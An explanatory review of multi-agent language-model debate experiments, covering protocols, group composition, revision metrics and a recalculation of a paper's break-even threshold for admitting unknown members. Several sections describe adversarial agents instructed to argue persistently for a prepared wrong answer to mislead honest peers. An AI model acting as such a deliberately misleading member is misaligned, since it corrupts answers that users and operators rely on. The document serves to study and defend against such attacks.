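# How peer composition affects outcomes in multi-agent LLM debate experiments

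## What a debate group is and what an experiment can vary in it

Multi-agent debate is a way to get one answer from several language models. Each model first answers the question alone, then reads what the others wrote and answers again, usually for a few rounds. At the end, a vote or some other rule picks a single answer. The models are the members of the group (papers also call the members agents, and the group a panel or team). Each place in the group is a slot, and the group's composition is which member fills each slot. An experiment on composition keeps the question and procedure the same, puts a different member into one or more slots, and checks what happens to the other members' answers.

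Composition matters because of an awkward feature of the procedure. A model that reads a peer's answer may find its own mistake there, or it may pick up the peer's mistake, and no step in the procedure sorts one case from the other. (The word "debate" also belongs to an older proposal in which models argue in turn before a human judge. In multi-agent debate the members normally share a goal, and many set-ups have no judge at all.)

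### The standard protocol

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) set out the usual procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, and most composition experiments still run it or something close to it:

1. In round 0 every member receives the question and answers it, with no access to the others.
2. A script copies each member's response into the next prompt of every other member.
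3. All members answer again at the same time, with the question, their own previous response and the others' previous responses in front of them.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
5. The answer that most members hold in the last round becomes the group's answer.

In the 2023 experiments, the members nearly always ended up agreeing, so the vote rarely affected the final answer. The results made the method popular. On arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 67.0% with a single copy of GPT-3.5 to 81.8% after three copies debated.

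Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, give the revision step in symbols. Slightly simplified, the response of member i in round t is

gᵢ(t) ~ lᵢ( q, gᵢ(t−1), {gⱼ(t−1) : j ≠ i} )

where q is the question, lᵢ is the language model in slot i, and the curly brackets hold the previous responses of all the other members. The "~" means that the output is a random draw. Round 0 has no peer responses in it, so a new member in slot j cannot affect anyone else's first answer, and if those first answers differ between two groups, chance did it. The new member's influence starts in round 1. From round 2 on it gets harder to trace, because the others have by then also influenced one another. For this reason Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, base their main comparisons on the step from round 0 to round 1.

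Papers differ on whether they count the independent first answers as a round. Du and colleagues label these answers "Round 1". Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, report debates of three rounds and Wynn and colleagues report two, but in both cases the agents revise their answers twice.

Many experiments depart from the standard design in some way. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, have three members speak in a fixed order. They set the group's answer either by vote or by taking the final answer of the last speaker, who is in slot 3. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), each member sees only a neighbour's answer. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) describes a setup more like a chatroom, where ten members speak in turn for 16 rounds, in an order that changes each round.

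The wording of the prompt is also part of the protocol. Du and colleagues found that prompts that made members more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. If an experiment changes the group's composition and also rewords the honest members' prompts, either change could explain a difference in the results.

Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found that the field had settled, largely by convention, on one pattern in which all agents read each other's messages verbatim and then vote. They count roughly a dozen interacting design decisions in any set-up and warn that comparisons across papers are unreliable when authors leave those decisions unstated. This is a good reason to give more weight to differences between two groups within one paper than to differences between two papers.

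### Who can fill a slot

Each member of a debate group runs on a model, has some level of ability at the task, and is given instructions and information. An experimenter can vary any of these, but not always separately, because changing the model nearly always changes the ability too. A group is uniform if all its members run on the same model and mixed if they don't. Of the 151 debate designs in the survey by Motger and colleagues, 81.5% use uniform groups and 27.8% use mixed ones, with some using both. The survey's searches ended in July 2025, so the current shares may differ.

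An honest member is told to answer correctly and given no misleading material. In the experiments of Wynn and colleagues, this is a model simply asked to answer "as accurately as possible".

A weaker member is also honest, but worse at the task. Wynn and colleagues put GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B in the same group. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-4o-mini alone answers 82.6% of questions correctly and Mistral-7B 34.0%. Strength therefore has to be measured on the task at hand. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) do this before any debate starts by having each model solve 100 logic puzzles alone. They then sort the models into high, medium and low performers, and their default group has one of each.

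A misinformed member is also instructed to answer correctly, but it has read something false. Becker and colleagues attach a short false passage to the question for some of the three members and do not warn them that it might be false.

Nilayam and colleagues define an adversarial member by its objective, which is to make the honest members change their answers for the worse. They prepare a plausible wrong answer and instruct the member to commit to it, argue for it briefly, and not check or hedge.

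In round 0, the weaker, the misinformed and the adversarial member may all give the same wrong answer with similar reasoning, so an honest reader could hardly tell them apart. In later rounds, a weaker or misinformed member revises like everyone else and the group can correct its mistake, while an adversarial member is supposed to keep its answer. Amayuelas and colleagues remind their adversarial member to do this after each round, so that the group does not persuade it to change.

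### What can happen to an answer

When a member revises, its answer can stay right, stay wrong, go from wrong to right, go from right to wrong, or go from one wrong answer to another wrong answer. Accuracy before and after the debate says very little about how often each of these happened. Here is an invented case, in which one honest member answers ten questions alone and then again after reading its peers:

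| Between round 0 and the end, the answer | Questions | Right at round 0 | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| stayed right | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| went from right to wrong | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| went from wrong to right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| stayed wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| went from one wrong answer to another | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Accuracy is 60% both times, even though half of the answers changed. A member that ignored its peers would also score 60% both times. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy couldn't distinguish a peer with no influence from one with a lot of influence in both directions.

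Nilayam and colleagues found something close to this when they compared two groups on hard competition mathematics, a uniform group of GPT-4.1 members and a group in which one GPT-4.1 member was adversarial. The honest members of the two groups finished with the same number of correct results, but their answers changed in sharply different ways on individual questions, and the differences roughly cancelled out. On some questions the adversary kept the others on a wrong answer they might otherwise have abandoned. On other questions its presence seems to have stopped them from changing a right answer to a wrong one, which the all-honest group tended to do.

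Papers rarely separate all five outcomes, and they differ in which ones they merge. Wynn and colleagues sort answers only by whether they were right or wrong before and after, so their wrong-to-wrong category includes both members that kept the same wrong answer and members that switched to a different one. Nilayam and colleagues separate changed from unchanged answers, but they count every change to a wrong answer as harmful, even if the earlier answer was also wrong. In the invented case, this gives three harmful changes out of five, although only two of those three replaced a right answer.

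This matters most on hard questions, where members often start out wrong and have many wrong answers to switch between. It does not arise on questions with two options, such as the yes-or-no moral judgments that Becker and colleagues use, because a member that abandons a wrong answer can only switch to the right one.

### Changing one slot

If the honest members of a group do worse after a new member joins, the experimenter needs a second group that is the same except for that slot to attribute this to the new member. The two groups should follow the same protocol and answer the same questions, since difficulty alone changes every rate. They should also have the same budget, meaning the amount of text or the number of answers that the members may produce. Nilayam and colleagues, for instance, hold the adversary to the same length limit as the honest members, so that it cannot gain influence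 just by writing more. Budget also matters when comparing a debate with a vote among models that never talk. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares three models debating for three rounds with nine independent answers from the same models.

Group accuracy also depends on whose answers are scored. If the new member's own answers count, a strong newcomer raises the group's accuracy and an adversary lowers it, even when no other member changes their answer. A comparison meant to measure influence should score only the slots that both groups have in common.

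Even careful designs often change more than one thing at once. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) compares three groups with identical questions, prompts and routing. One has three GPT-5.6 Terra members, and another has GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, the last two from other developers. Because two of the three members differ, the comparison can't separate the effect of one new model from that of the other. Wu and colleagues vary one factor at a time from a fixed starting group, but their test of group size goes from three members to four by adding the strongest model. A gain there could come from the extra member or from its strength.

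Even a swap confined to one slot changes two things in a group of fixed size, because a wrong member can only come in if a right one leaves. In *Believed but Not Said*, for example, a group of ten with k adversaries has 10 − k honest members. In a group of three, an honest member has only two peers, so a single swap replaces half of what it reads. It gains an opponent and loses a possible ally. The loss of the ally probably has an effect of its own. Wynn and colleagues found that members gave up right answers most often when no peer agreed with them, and less often as the number of agreeing peers rose. This correlation is consistent with such an effect, though isolated members may simply have faced harder questions.

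The swap also lowers the accuracy of the group's vote, even before any persuasion happens. If three honest members are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, a majority of them is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If one of them is replaced with a member that is always wrong, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which happens 64% of the time (0.8²), a drop of about 26 points. Real members tend to miss the same questions, so the real drop would be smaller, and it would be zero if the honest members always missed exactly the same ones.

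Adding the wrong member as a fourth and keeping all three honest ones would preserve the ally, but it would also make the group larger and give everyone more to read. There doesn't seem to be a way to introduce the wrong member without changing something else.

The first experiments with bad members mostly reported the overall loss in performance. Amayuelas and colleagues gave one of three members a wrong answer to defend and found that the accuracy of the group's vote, which included the adversary's own, fell by between 10% and almost 40%. In the same year, Huang, Zhou and colleagues, in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), made one agent at a time faulty in six multi-agent systems, only one of which was a debate. Performance dropped by an average of 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in chains.

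Nilayam and colleagues split such a loss into parts by adding a comparison group in which an honest newcomer takes the adversary's slot. The gap between this group and the adversary's group combines the improvement the honest newcomer would have brought with any harm the adversary does relative to the original group.

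## Replacing one member in an otherwise identical group

In their main comparison, Nilayam and colleagues vary only one member of a three-member group. The first group is uniform. The second replaces one member with an honest one on a different model, and the third keeps that replacement but tells it to defend a wrong answer. The other two members (the "original members") stay the same in all three groups.

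The findings depend a lot on the choice of measure. In one setting, the adversarial newcomer seems to do almost no harm compared with the uniform group by the paper's main measure, but the original members finish that debate with about half the accuracy.

### The set-up

The researchers ran the comparison in three settings:

- Llama-3.1-70B members, with gpt-oss-120b as the newcomer, on MATH-hard
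- GPT-4.1 members, again with gpt-oss-120b as the newcomer, on MATH-hard
- Llama-1B members, with Gemma-2B as the newcomer, on GSM8K

MATH-hard consists of 262 competition problems from the two hardest levels of MATH-500, a standard test set. The researchers chose it partly because its problems have many plausible wrong answers. The GSM8K set used here consists of 1,319 easier arithmetic word problems. The Llama models come from Meta, Gemma from Google, and GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI. All the models date from 2024 or 2025.

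Each debate has five rounds including round 0, so every member can revise four times. The sampling temperature is 0, which should make a model's output identical each time, but in practice it still varies slightly. The researchers therefore ran each group three times on every question, and they call these runs replicates.

The main rates cover only the step from round 0 to round 1, where the newcomer's influence is easiest to trace, so they exclude harm that builds up over several rounds.

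With two original members, 262 questions and three replicates, a MATH-hard group can have at most 1,572 such steps, and a GSM8K group at most 7,914. The published totals for the mixed groups fit these limits (7,908 for the small models with the honest newcomer), so the count can't include the newcomer's answers. The uniform GPT-4.1 group's total is 2,236, so it must include all three members, but this shouldn't matter because they are copies of one model.

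### What the harmful-revision rate counts

Take all the steps in which a member has a readable answer both before and after, and call their number N. Let C be the number of steps in which the answer changes, and H the number of changes that end in a wrong answer. Then

revision rate = C / N

harmful-revision rate = H / C

The revision rate measures how often members change their answers. The harmful-revision rate is the share of those changes that end in a wrong answer, including changes from one wrong answer to another.

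The measure comes from *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026), which studied models revising their answers without an adversary present. In each of its 14 sets of runs, some with uniform groups in debate and others with single models reviewing their own work, between 53% and 94% of changes ended wrong. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its MATH-hard answers alone, the figure was 65%. In a uniform group of gpt-oss-120b, the strong model swapped in during the later experiment, members changed their answers in only 3.1% of steps, but 73% of those changes ended wrong.

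A high rate is therefore normal, even without a bad influence. This is likely because members mostly keep their answers on questions they find easy, so their changes are concentrated on questions they can't solve, where they replace one wrong answer with another.

Some of the answer changes on MATH-hard may only be changes in format. A script compares the answers as text, so a member that writes 12π in one round and 37.7 in the next counts as having changed its answer. In the earlier paper, Nilayam and colleagues rescored the MATH-hard runs with a more lenient rule, and the rate stayed above 50% in every set, so formatting can shift the rate a little but doesn't explain why it is so high.

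Unreadable answers leave a bigger gap in the data. In the Llama setting, they remove about 11% of the original members' steps when the newcomer is honest and about 15% when it is adversarial.

### How the original members' answers changed

| Setting | Group | Answers changed (% of steps) | Harmful-revision rate (%) | Changed to a wrong answer (% of steps) | Changed to the right answer (% of steps) |
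|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH-hard | Uniform | 12.3 | 89.1 | 11.0 | 1.3 |
| | Honest newcomer | 42.2 | 35.2 | 14.8 | 27.3 |
| | Adversarial newcomer | 44.2 | 90.0 | 39.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-hard | Uniform | 17.9 | 73.6 | 13.2 | 4.7 |
| | Honest newcomer | 20.6 | 58.8 | 12.1 | 8.5 |
| | Adversarial newcomer | 18.4 | 75.7 | 14.0 | 4.5 |
| Small models, GSM8K | Uniform | 38.1 | 84.0 | 32.0 | 6.1 |
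| | Honest newcomer | 42.9 | 74.9 | 32.1 | 10.8 |
| | Adversarial newcomer | 48.6 | 86.8 | 42.2 | 6.4 |

The effects are largest in the Llama setting. Per 1,000 steps, members of the uniform group change 123 answers, 110 to a wrong answer and 13 to the right one, for a harmful-revision rate of 89%. With the honest newcomer, the original members change about 422 answers over the same number of steps, 148 to a wrong answer and 273 to the right one, and the rate drops to 35%.

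The rate fell even though the original members made about a third more harmful changes (148 compared with 110), because corrective changes became roughly twenty times as common.

When the newcomer is adversarial, the original members change 442 answers per 1,000 steps, 398 of them to a wrong answer and 44 to the right one. Harmful changes are 3.6 times as frequent as in the uniform group, and corrective changes are 3.4 times as frequent. Because both increased by about the same factor, the share of changes that are harmful is 90%, almost exactly what it was in the uniform group.

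Nilayam and colleagues give the absolute figures in an appendix. In the main text, they interpret the adversary's damage in this setting as the loss of the large gain that an honest newcomer would have brought. That explains part of the damage, but the adversary also leads the original members into many more wrong answers than they would have reached among themselves, and the rate barely reflects this.

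GPT-4.1 members react far less. The honest newcomer nearly doubles their corrective changes, from 4.7% to 8.5% of steps, and slightly reduces harmful ones. The adversary leaves both rates close to the uniform group's. With the small models, the honest newcomer increases corrective changes but has no visible effect on harmful ones (32.0% and 32.1% of steps), while the adversary raises harmful changes to 42.2%.

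The researchers stress that in all three settings the rate falls with an honest newcomer and rises with an adversarial one. The fall is well supported, but the evidence for the rise is weaker because the increases are only 0.9, 2.1 and 2.8 points. Across the three replicates, the rate has a standard deviation of 2.5 points in the uniform Llama group and 3.7 points in the uniform GPT-4.1 group, so the increases of 0.9 and 2.1 points could easily be noise. Only the 2.8-point increase, in the small-model setting, stands out from the variation between runs, partly because GSM8K provides thousands of changes, compared with 175 in the uniform Llama group.

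### Wrong answers that replace wrong answers

How much of H consists of members that were wrong already? The paper doesn't separate the two kinds of harmful change, but one can work out the split from its accuracy figures. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes down the relation needed for this. Zhang studies single models that revise their own answers, but the bookkeeping is the same in a debate:

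change in accuracy = (wrong-to-right changes − right-to-wrong changes) / number of answers

Moving from one wrong answer to another has no effect on accuracy. In the uniform small-model group, accuracy went from 41.8% at round 0 to 40.8% at round 1, a fall of 1.0 point. Wrong-to-right changes made up 6.1% of steps, so right-to-wrong changes must have made up about 7.1%. Harmful changes came to 32.0% in total, which leaves 24.9% for changes from one wrong answer to another. The same subtraction works for the other two groups:

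| Small models on GSM8K, % of steps | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6.1 | 7.1 | 24.9 |
| Honest newcomer | 10.8 | 7.2 | 24.9 |
| Adversarial newcomer | 6.4 | 12.4 | 29.8 |

In the uniform group, nearly four out of five harmful changes do not lower accuracy, because the member is wrong both before and after the change. This largely explains why the rate is close to its maximum for weak members, who start with many wrong answers. The subtraction is less reliable for the Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1 groups, where more answers are unreadable, but it suggests that around two thirds of the harmful changes in their uniform groups were also of this kind.

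These figures don't fit Nilayam and colleagues' statement in the earlier paper that changes away from a right answer are rare, at under 2% of all changes. If that held in the uniform small-model group, its accuracy would have risen by about five points at the first revision, but it fell by one point.

The honest newcomer helped wrong members find the right answer but didn't help members who were already right keep theirs. They lost about 17% of their right answers with or without it. The adversary didn't change how often wrong members corrected their answers, compared with the uniform group, but it raised the loss of right answers to 29%.

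A follow-up, *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026), separately measures the share of initially wrong answers that members correct and the share of initially right answers that they lose. It covers nine pairings of original members with a newcomer, including the three above. On average, making the newcomer adversarial instead of honest lowered the share corrected by 15.25 points and raised the share lost by 7.67 points. With an honest newcomer, the share lost was 0.78 points lower than in the uniform groups, which is within the margin of error. The pattern in the small-model table therefore seems to hold more widely. Honest newcomers help by correcting wrong answers, with little sign that they protect right ones.

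### Bonus, penalty and the break-even prior

Nilayam and colleagues summarize each setting with four quantities. Here, b is the harmful-revision rate in the uniform group, h is the rate with the honest newcomer, and a is the rate with the adversarial one. Lower rates are better.

- The honest bonus is b − h, the improvement that an honest newcomer brings.
- The adversarial penalty is a − b, the deterioration that an adversarial newcomer brings.
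- The replacement cost is a − h, the loss when an honest newcomer turns out to be, or becomes, an adversarial one. It equals the bonus plus the penalty.
- The break-even prior, q*, is the probability of an adversarial newcomer at which the swap stops being worthwhile.

In the Llama setting, the bonus is 89.1 − 35.2 = 53.9 points, the penalty is 90.0 − 89.1 = 0.9, and the replacement cost is 54.8.

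The break-even prior is for someone who has to decide whether to let a newcomer into the group without knowing its intentions. Suppose the newcomer is adversarial with probability q. The expected rate after the swap is (1 − q)h + qa, and the swap pays if this is lower than b:

(1 − q)h + qa < b

q(a − h) < b − h

q < (b − h) / (a − h) = bonus / (bonus + penalty) = q*

q* is 53.9 / 54.8 = 98.4% in the Llama setting, 87.6% for GPT-4.1, and 76.5% for the small models. The researchers conclude from these values that mixed groups are worthwhile under a wide range of assumptions about how trustworthy the newcomer is.

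Taken literally, the 98.4% figure means, surprisingly, that the owner of a Llama group should accept a newcomer from a pool in which 98 out of 100 are adversaries. A user of the group would presumably care more about right answers than about a low share of harmful changes, so it makes sense to apply the formula to accuracy as well.

### The same formula with accuracy

The paper gives the honest members' accuracy after each round:

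| Setting | Group | Round 0 (%) | Round 1 (%) | Last round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Uniform | 44.3 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| | Honest newcomer | 43.8 | 69.8 | 71.1 |
| | Adversarial newcomer | 43.7 | 34.2 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Uniform | 75.8 | 75.6 | 74.8 |
| | Honest newcomer | 75.9 | 80.4 | 81.4 |
| | Adversarial newcomer | 76.5 | 75.3 | 74.5 |
| Small models | Uniform | 41.8 | 40.8 | 40.1 |
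| | Honest newcomer | 42.5 | 46.1 | 43.7 |
| | Adversarial newcomer | 42.2 | 36.2 | 33.2 |

Nilayam and colleagues don't calculate a break-even prior from these numbers. What follows is a recalculation that puts their accuracies into their formula. Higher is now better, so the subtractions run the other way. For Llama in the last round:

bonus = 71.1 − 41.8 = 29.3

penalty = 41.8 − 21.8 = 20.0

q* = 29.3 / (29.3 + 20.0) ≈ 59%

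For GPT-4.1 the bonus is 6.6 and the penalty 0.3, which gives about 96%. For the small models the bonus is 3.6 and the penalty 6.9, which gives about 34%. The next table puts these next to the published values, along with the result for accuracy at round 1:

| Setting | Measure | Bonus | Penalty | Replacement cost | q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Harmful-revision rate, round 1 (published) | 53.9 | 0.9 | 54.8 | 98.4% |
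| | Accuracy, round 1 | 27.8 | 7.8 | 35.6 | 78% |
| | Accuracy, last round | 29.3 | 20.0 | 49.3 | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | Harmful-revision rate, round 1 (published) | 14.8 | 2.1 | 16.9 | 87.6% |
| | Accuracy, round 1 | 4.8 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 94% |
| | Accuracy, last round | 6.6 | 0.3 | 6.9 | 96% |
| Small models | Harmful-revision rate, round 1 (published) | 9.1 | 2.8 | 11.9 | 76.5% |
| | Accuracy, round 1 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 9.9 | 54% |
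| | Accuracy, last round | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 34% |

Judging the swap by final accuracy instead of the harmful-revision rate can reverse the advice. Suppose the owner of the Llama group thinks a newcomer has a 90% chance of being adversarial. The expected harmful-revision rate after the swap is 0.1 × 35.2 + 0.9 × 90.0 = 84.5%, which is lower than the uniform group's 89.1%, so the swap is better by the published formula. But the expected final accuracy is 0.1 × 71.1 + 0.9 × 21.8 = 26.7%, about 15 points lower than the 41.8% expected if the group stays as it is.

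The ranking of the settings also depends on the measure. The Llama group is the safest one to swap an unknown model into when judged by harmful-revision rate, but the GPT-4.1 group is the safest when judged by accuracy, because its members hardly follow the adversary. Also judged by accuracy, the small models should get a new member only if it is more likely than not to be honest.

The gap between the measures has two causes, which the round 1 figures help to separate. One is the measure itself. When calculated from accuracy at the same round, q* for Llama drops from the published 98% to 78%, and q* for the small models drops from about 76% to 54%. A weak uniform group's harmful-revision rate starts close to its maximum, largely because it includes many changes from one wrong answer to another. An honest newcomer has plenty of room to lower that rate, but an adversary can't raise it much,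 so the penalty is tiny however many right answers the members lose.

The other reason is that the benefit from an honest newcomer appears sooner than the harm from an adversary. In the Llama group, the original members gain 26.0 points with an honest newcomer in the first revision and 1.3 points over the next three. With an adversary, they lose 9.5 points in the first revision and another 12.4 after that, probably because an original member that has switched to a wrong answer gives the other one more wrong answer to read. A measurement that stops after the first revision therefore captures nearly all of the benefit but less than half of the harm. Among the small models, the benefit shrinks after round 1 while the harm keeps growing.

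The recalculated values also have weaknesses. The GPT-4.1 value depends on a penalty of 0.3 points, which is about five answers out of 1,572, and the three GPT-4.1 groups started from slightly different accuracies by chance. Comparing each group's change since round 0 instead of its final accuracy gives a q* of about 87% for GPT-4.1, 61% for Llama and 28% for the small models. The ranking stays the same, but none of these values is accurate to the nearest percentage point.

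They also describe the average accuracy of the honest members, but a user of the group sees only its final answer. If the group votes, the newcomer's vote counts too. The published averages don't show how often the original members were wrong on the same questions, so q* can't be calculated for the vote.

Finally, the formula treats a lost answer and a gained answer as equally important. Nilayam and colleagues point out that the threshold should be lower for someone who minds new errors more than missed corrections. Zhang expresses this preference as a weight λ on harmful changes, and the same idea works here:

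q* = bonus / (bonus + λ × penalty)

If a point of accuracy lost to an adversary counts double (λ = 2), the final-round thresholds fall to about 42% for Llama and 21% for the small models, while GPT-4.1's stays above 90%.

### What differs between the groups

The honest and adversarial newcomers have the same model, slot, questions and length limit. They differ only in their objective and the instructions that convey it, so the replacement cost is the least confounded of the four quantities. It is also less sensitive than q* to the choice of measure. For Llama it is 54.8 points by the harmful-revision rate and 49.3 by final accuracy, far larger than in the other two settings by either measure.

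The bonus and the penalty also depend on a comparison with the uniform group, which is less clean because the swap changes ability as well as model family. When gpt-oss-120b replaces one Llama-3.1-70B, the new member comes from another family and is also much better at math. The new member was the stronger model in all three settings. In the follow-up, Nilayam and colleagues report each model's accuracy in a uniform group before any debate. On MATH-hard, it was 80.2% for gpt-oss-120b, 44.2% for Llama-3.1-70B and 75.9% for GPT-4.1. On a sample of 100 GSM8K questions, it was 61.0% for Gemma-2B and 37.7% for Llama-1B.

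The honest bonus therefore doesn't measure what diversity contributes. A Llama member that reads a correct solution by gpt-oss-120b may benefit because the other model approaches the problem differently, or simply because the solution is correct. Separating these explanations requires varying ability and model family independently. The accuracies make the second explanation at least plausible. With the honest newcomer, the Llama members finish at 71.1%, well above where they started but below the 80.2% that gpt-oss-120b reaches without them. In the GPT-4.1 setting, the newcomer's lead is only 4.3 points and the members gain much less. Both models in that setting also come from the same developer, so it's unclear how different they are.

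Differences between the three settings are even harder to interpret. The small-model setting differs from the Llama setting in its original members, newcomer and benchmark, any of which could explain its smaller bonus.

Members of the uniform group also read one another's responses, so the group isn't a baseline without influence. They also get a second chance at the question, which changes answers by itself. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), models that reconsidered multiple-choice questions without seeing any peer changed 37% of their answers. In the earlier paper, GPT-4.1 changed about 10% of its MATH-hard answers when Nilayam and colleagues had it review them alone. All three groups in the matched comparison get this second chance, so it shouldn't create a difference between them, but it means that the uniform Llama group's 89.1% can't be attributed to bad influence among its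 members.

The adversarial penalty has the same weakness as the bonus. The adversarial group replaces the uniform group's third Llama with gpt-oss-120b instructed to mislead, so both the model and the objective change. A stronger model might argue for a wrong answer more convincingly, so part of the penalty might reflect its ability. Isolating the effect of adversarial instructions requires running the adversary on the same model as the other members.

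## Groups that already contain an adversary

Nilayam and colleagues also ask whether replacing one honest member with an honest member on a different model protects the others when the group already contains one adversary.

To find out, they built groups with a same-family adversary, one that runs on the same model as the honest members. This also separates the effect of the adversary's instructions from the effect of its ability, which the matched comparison could not do.

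In the Llama setting, which gives the main result, honest members with a same-family adversary lose a correct answer on 30.8% of the questions they all answered correctly at the start. The figure falls to 6.1% when the group also includes an honest newcomer. Nilayam and colleagues conclude that mixing models can work as a defense, but some of the drop comes from a change in whose answers they counted.

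### The three groups

| Group | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Honest, original model | Honest, original model | Honest, original model |
| Same-family adversary | Honest, original model | Honest, original model | Adversarial, original model |
| Contaminated mixed | Honest, original model | Adversarial, original model | Honest newcomer |

The original model is Llama-3.1-70B or GPT-4.1, and the newcomer is always gpt-oss-120b. The researchers ran the Llama groups on MATH-hard and the GPT-4.1 groups on both MATH-hard and 682 college-level science problems from SciBench. The debates have the same number of rounds and replicates as before.

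The clean group and the same-family adversary group differ only in the objective and instructions given to the member in slot 3. Even so, the other two members lose an ally as well as gain an opponent.

The contaminated mixed group keeps the adversary and replaces one honest original member with the newcomer. The adversary also moves from slot 3 to slot 2, but this should matter little when everyone answers at the same time. The remaining original member still reads responses from one adversary and one honest peer, but that peer is now a different model and, at least on MATH-hard, differs in ability. If the newcomer helps, the comparison can't show whether a stronger peer from the original members' model family would have helped as much.

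### What the flip rate counts

Let A be the number of questions that all honest members answer correctly in round 0, and F the number of those on which at least one honest member is wrong in the last round. Then

flip rate = F / A

Each of the three runs counts separately, so one question can enter A up to three times.

Unlike the harmful-revision rate, the flip rate excludes members that were wrong from the start, follows the debate to the end instead of stopping after the first revision, and divides by the number of questions at risk instead of the number of changes. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) points out that a raw count of flips is not enough to compare debates, because a group with more correct members has more correct answers to lose.

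| Setting | Group | Flip rate, % (95% interval) | Harmful-revision rate, % (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH-hard | Clean | 13.6 (10.4–17.6) | 89.1 (84.8–92.3) |
| | Same-family adversary | 30.8 (26.1–35.9) | 87.2 (83.4–90.3) |
| | Contaminated mixed | 6.1 (4.0–9.3) | 43.7 (38.8–48.7) |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-hard | Clean | 8.7 (6.7–11.4) | 73.8 (69.2–77.8) |
| | Same-family adversary | 9.1 (7.0–11.8) | 72.5 (66.9–77.4) |
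| | Contaminated mixed | 5.4 (3.8–7.6) | 55.9 (49.3–62.2) |
| GPT-4.1, SciBench | Clean | 0.4 (0.2–0.9) | 60.9 (57.5–64.2) |
| | Same-family adversary | 7.3 (6.0–8.8) | 64.4 (60.8–67.7) |
| | Contaminated mixed | 2.6 (1.9–3.7) | 56.4 (52.9–59.9) |

In the Llama setting, the same-family adversary more than doubles the flip rate, although the harmful-revision rate falls slightly. The flip rate rises because members change their answers much more often, in 38.5% of steps instead of 21.8%, while the proportion of harmful changes stays about the same. Multiplying the two rates shows that changes to a wrong answer at the first revision rise from about 19% of steps (0.218 × 0.891) to about 34% (0.385 × 0.872). These revision rates aren't comparable with those in the matched comparison, where the clean Llama group's was 12.3%, because Nilayam and colleagues select members and questions differently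 in the two analyses.

SciBench is an even clearer example. The GPT-4.1 group's flip rate, which measures how often it loses a right answer, rises from 0.4% without an adversary to 7.3% with one. The harmful-revision rate rises by only 3.5 points, and its intervals for the two conditions overlap.

The flip rate also misses the harm an adversary does by stopping the others from correcting a wrong answer, because the question never enters A.

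The three flip-rate intervals don't overlap in the Llama and SciBench settings, but they all overlap for GPT-4.1 on MATH-hard. In that setting, the clean and same-family adversary intervals are nearly identical, so there is no sign that the adversary did harm. The contaminated mixed interval overlaps the same-family adversary interval only between 7.0% and 7.6%. So small an overlap would normally still suggest a real difference, but the intervals are probably too narrow because they treat three runs of one question as three separate questions.

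In the Llama row, the contaminated mixed group has an adversary, yet its flip rate is less than half that of the clean group, which has none.

### Opposite changes that cancel out

To investigate the GPT-4.1 result on MATH-hard, Nilayam and colleagues followed individual trajectories, meaning one member's sequence of answers to one question in one run. The clean group and the same-family adversary group share two honest slots, which gives 2 × 262 × 3 = 1,572 pairs of trajectories.

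In both groups, 1,173 trajectories ended with the right answer, or 74.6%. But they weren't the same 1,173:

| Pattern | Right only without the adversary | Right only with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs with different outcomes | 78 | 78 |
| Both started right, and one lost the answer late | 27 | 28 |
| Both started wrong, and one found the answer | 16 | 13 |

About 10% of the trajectories (156 of 1,572) ended differently, but the average difference was exactly zero. This count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) examined systems that answer questions from retrieved documents and found 40 questions in one test set where changing the document collection reliably changed the answer. On 35 of them, the answers before and after both counted as wrong, so the change did not affect a right-or-wrong score.

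Nilayam and colleagues attribute the two columns to opposite effects of the adversary, which keeps the other agents from correcting some wrong answers and from abandoning some right ones. In their example of the second effect, a clean group changes a correct exact expression to a nearby decimal. This might partly be the same formatting problem as with 12π and 37.7.

Chance could also explain the 78 and 78, and more simply. If the same clean group debates the same questions twice, some trajectories will end differently with no adversary involved, and those differences should split about evenly between the two runs. The two patterns in the lower rows of the table account for 43 pairs in one column and 41 in the other. Some of the remaining pairs may already have differed in round 0, before the adversary could affect anyone.

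Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't rule this out. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had models grade the same answers repeatedly, and GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4.1, still reversed 7.9% of its judgments at temperature 0. The figure comes from grading rather than competition mathematics, so it doesn't carry over directly, but it is similar in size to the 10% of trajectories at issue here. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), most of the closed models tested changed their answers to a multiple-choice question about as often when it was repeated unchanged as when its options were reordered. Without the repeats, an experimenter could have attributed all of the changes to the reordering.

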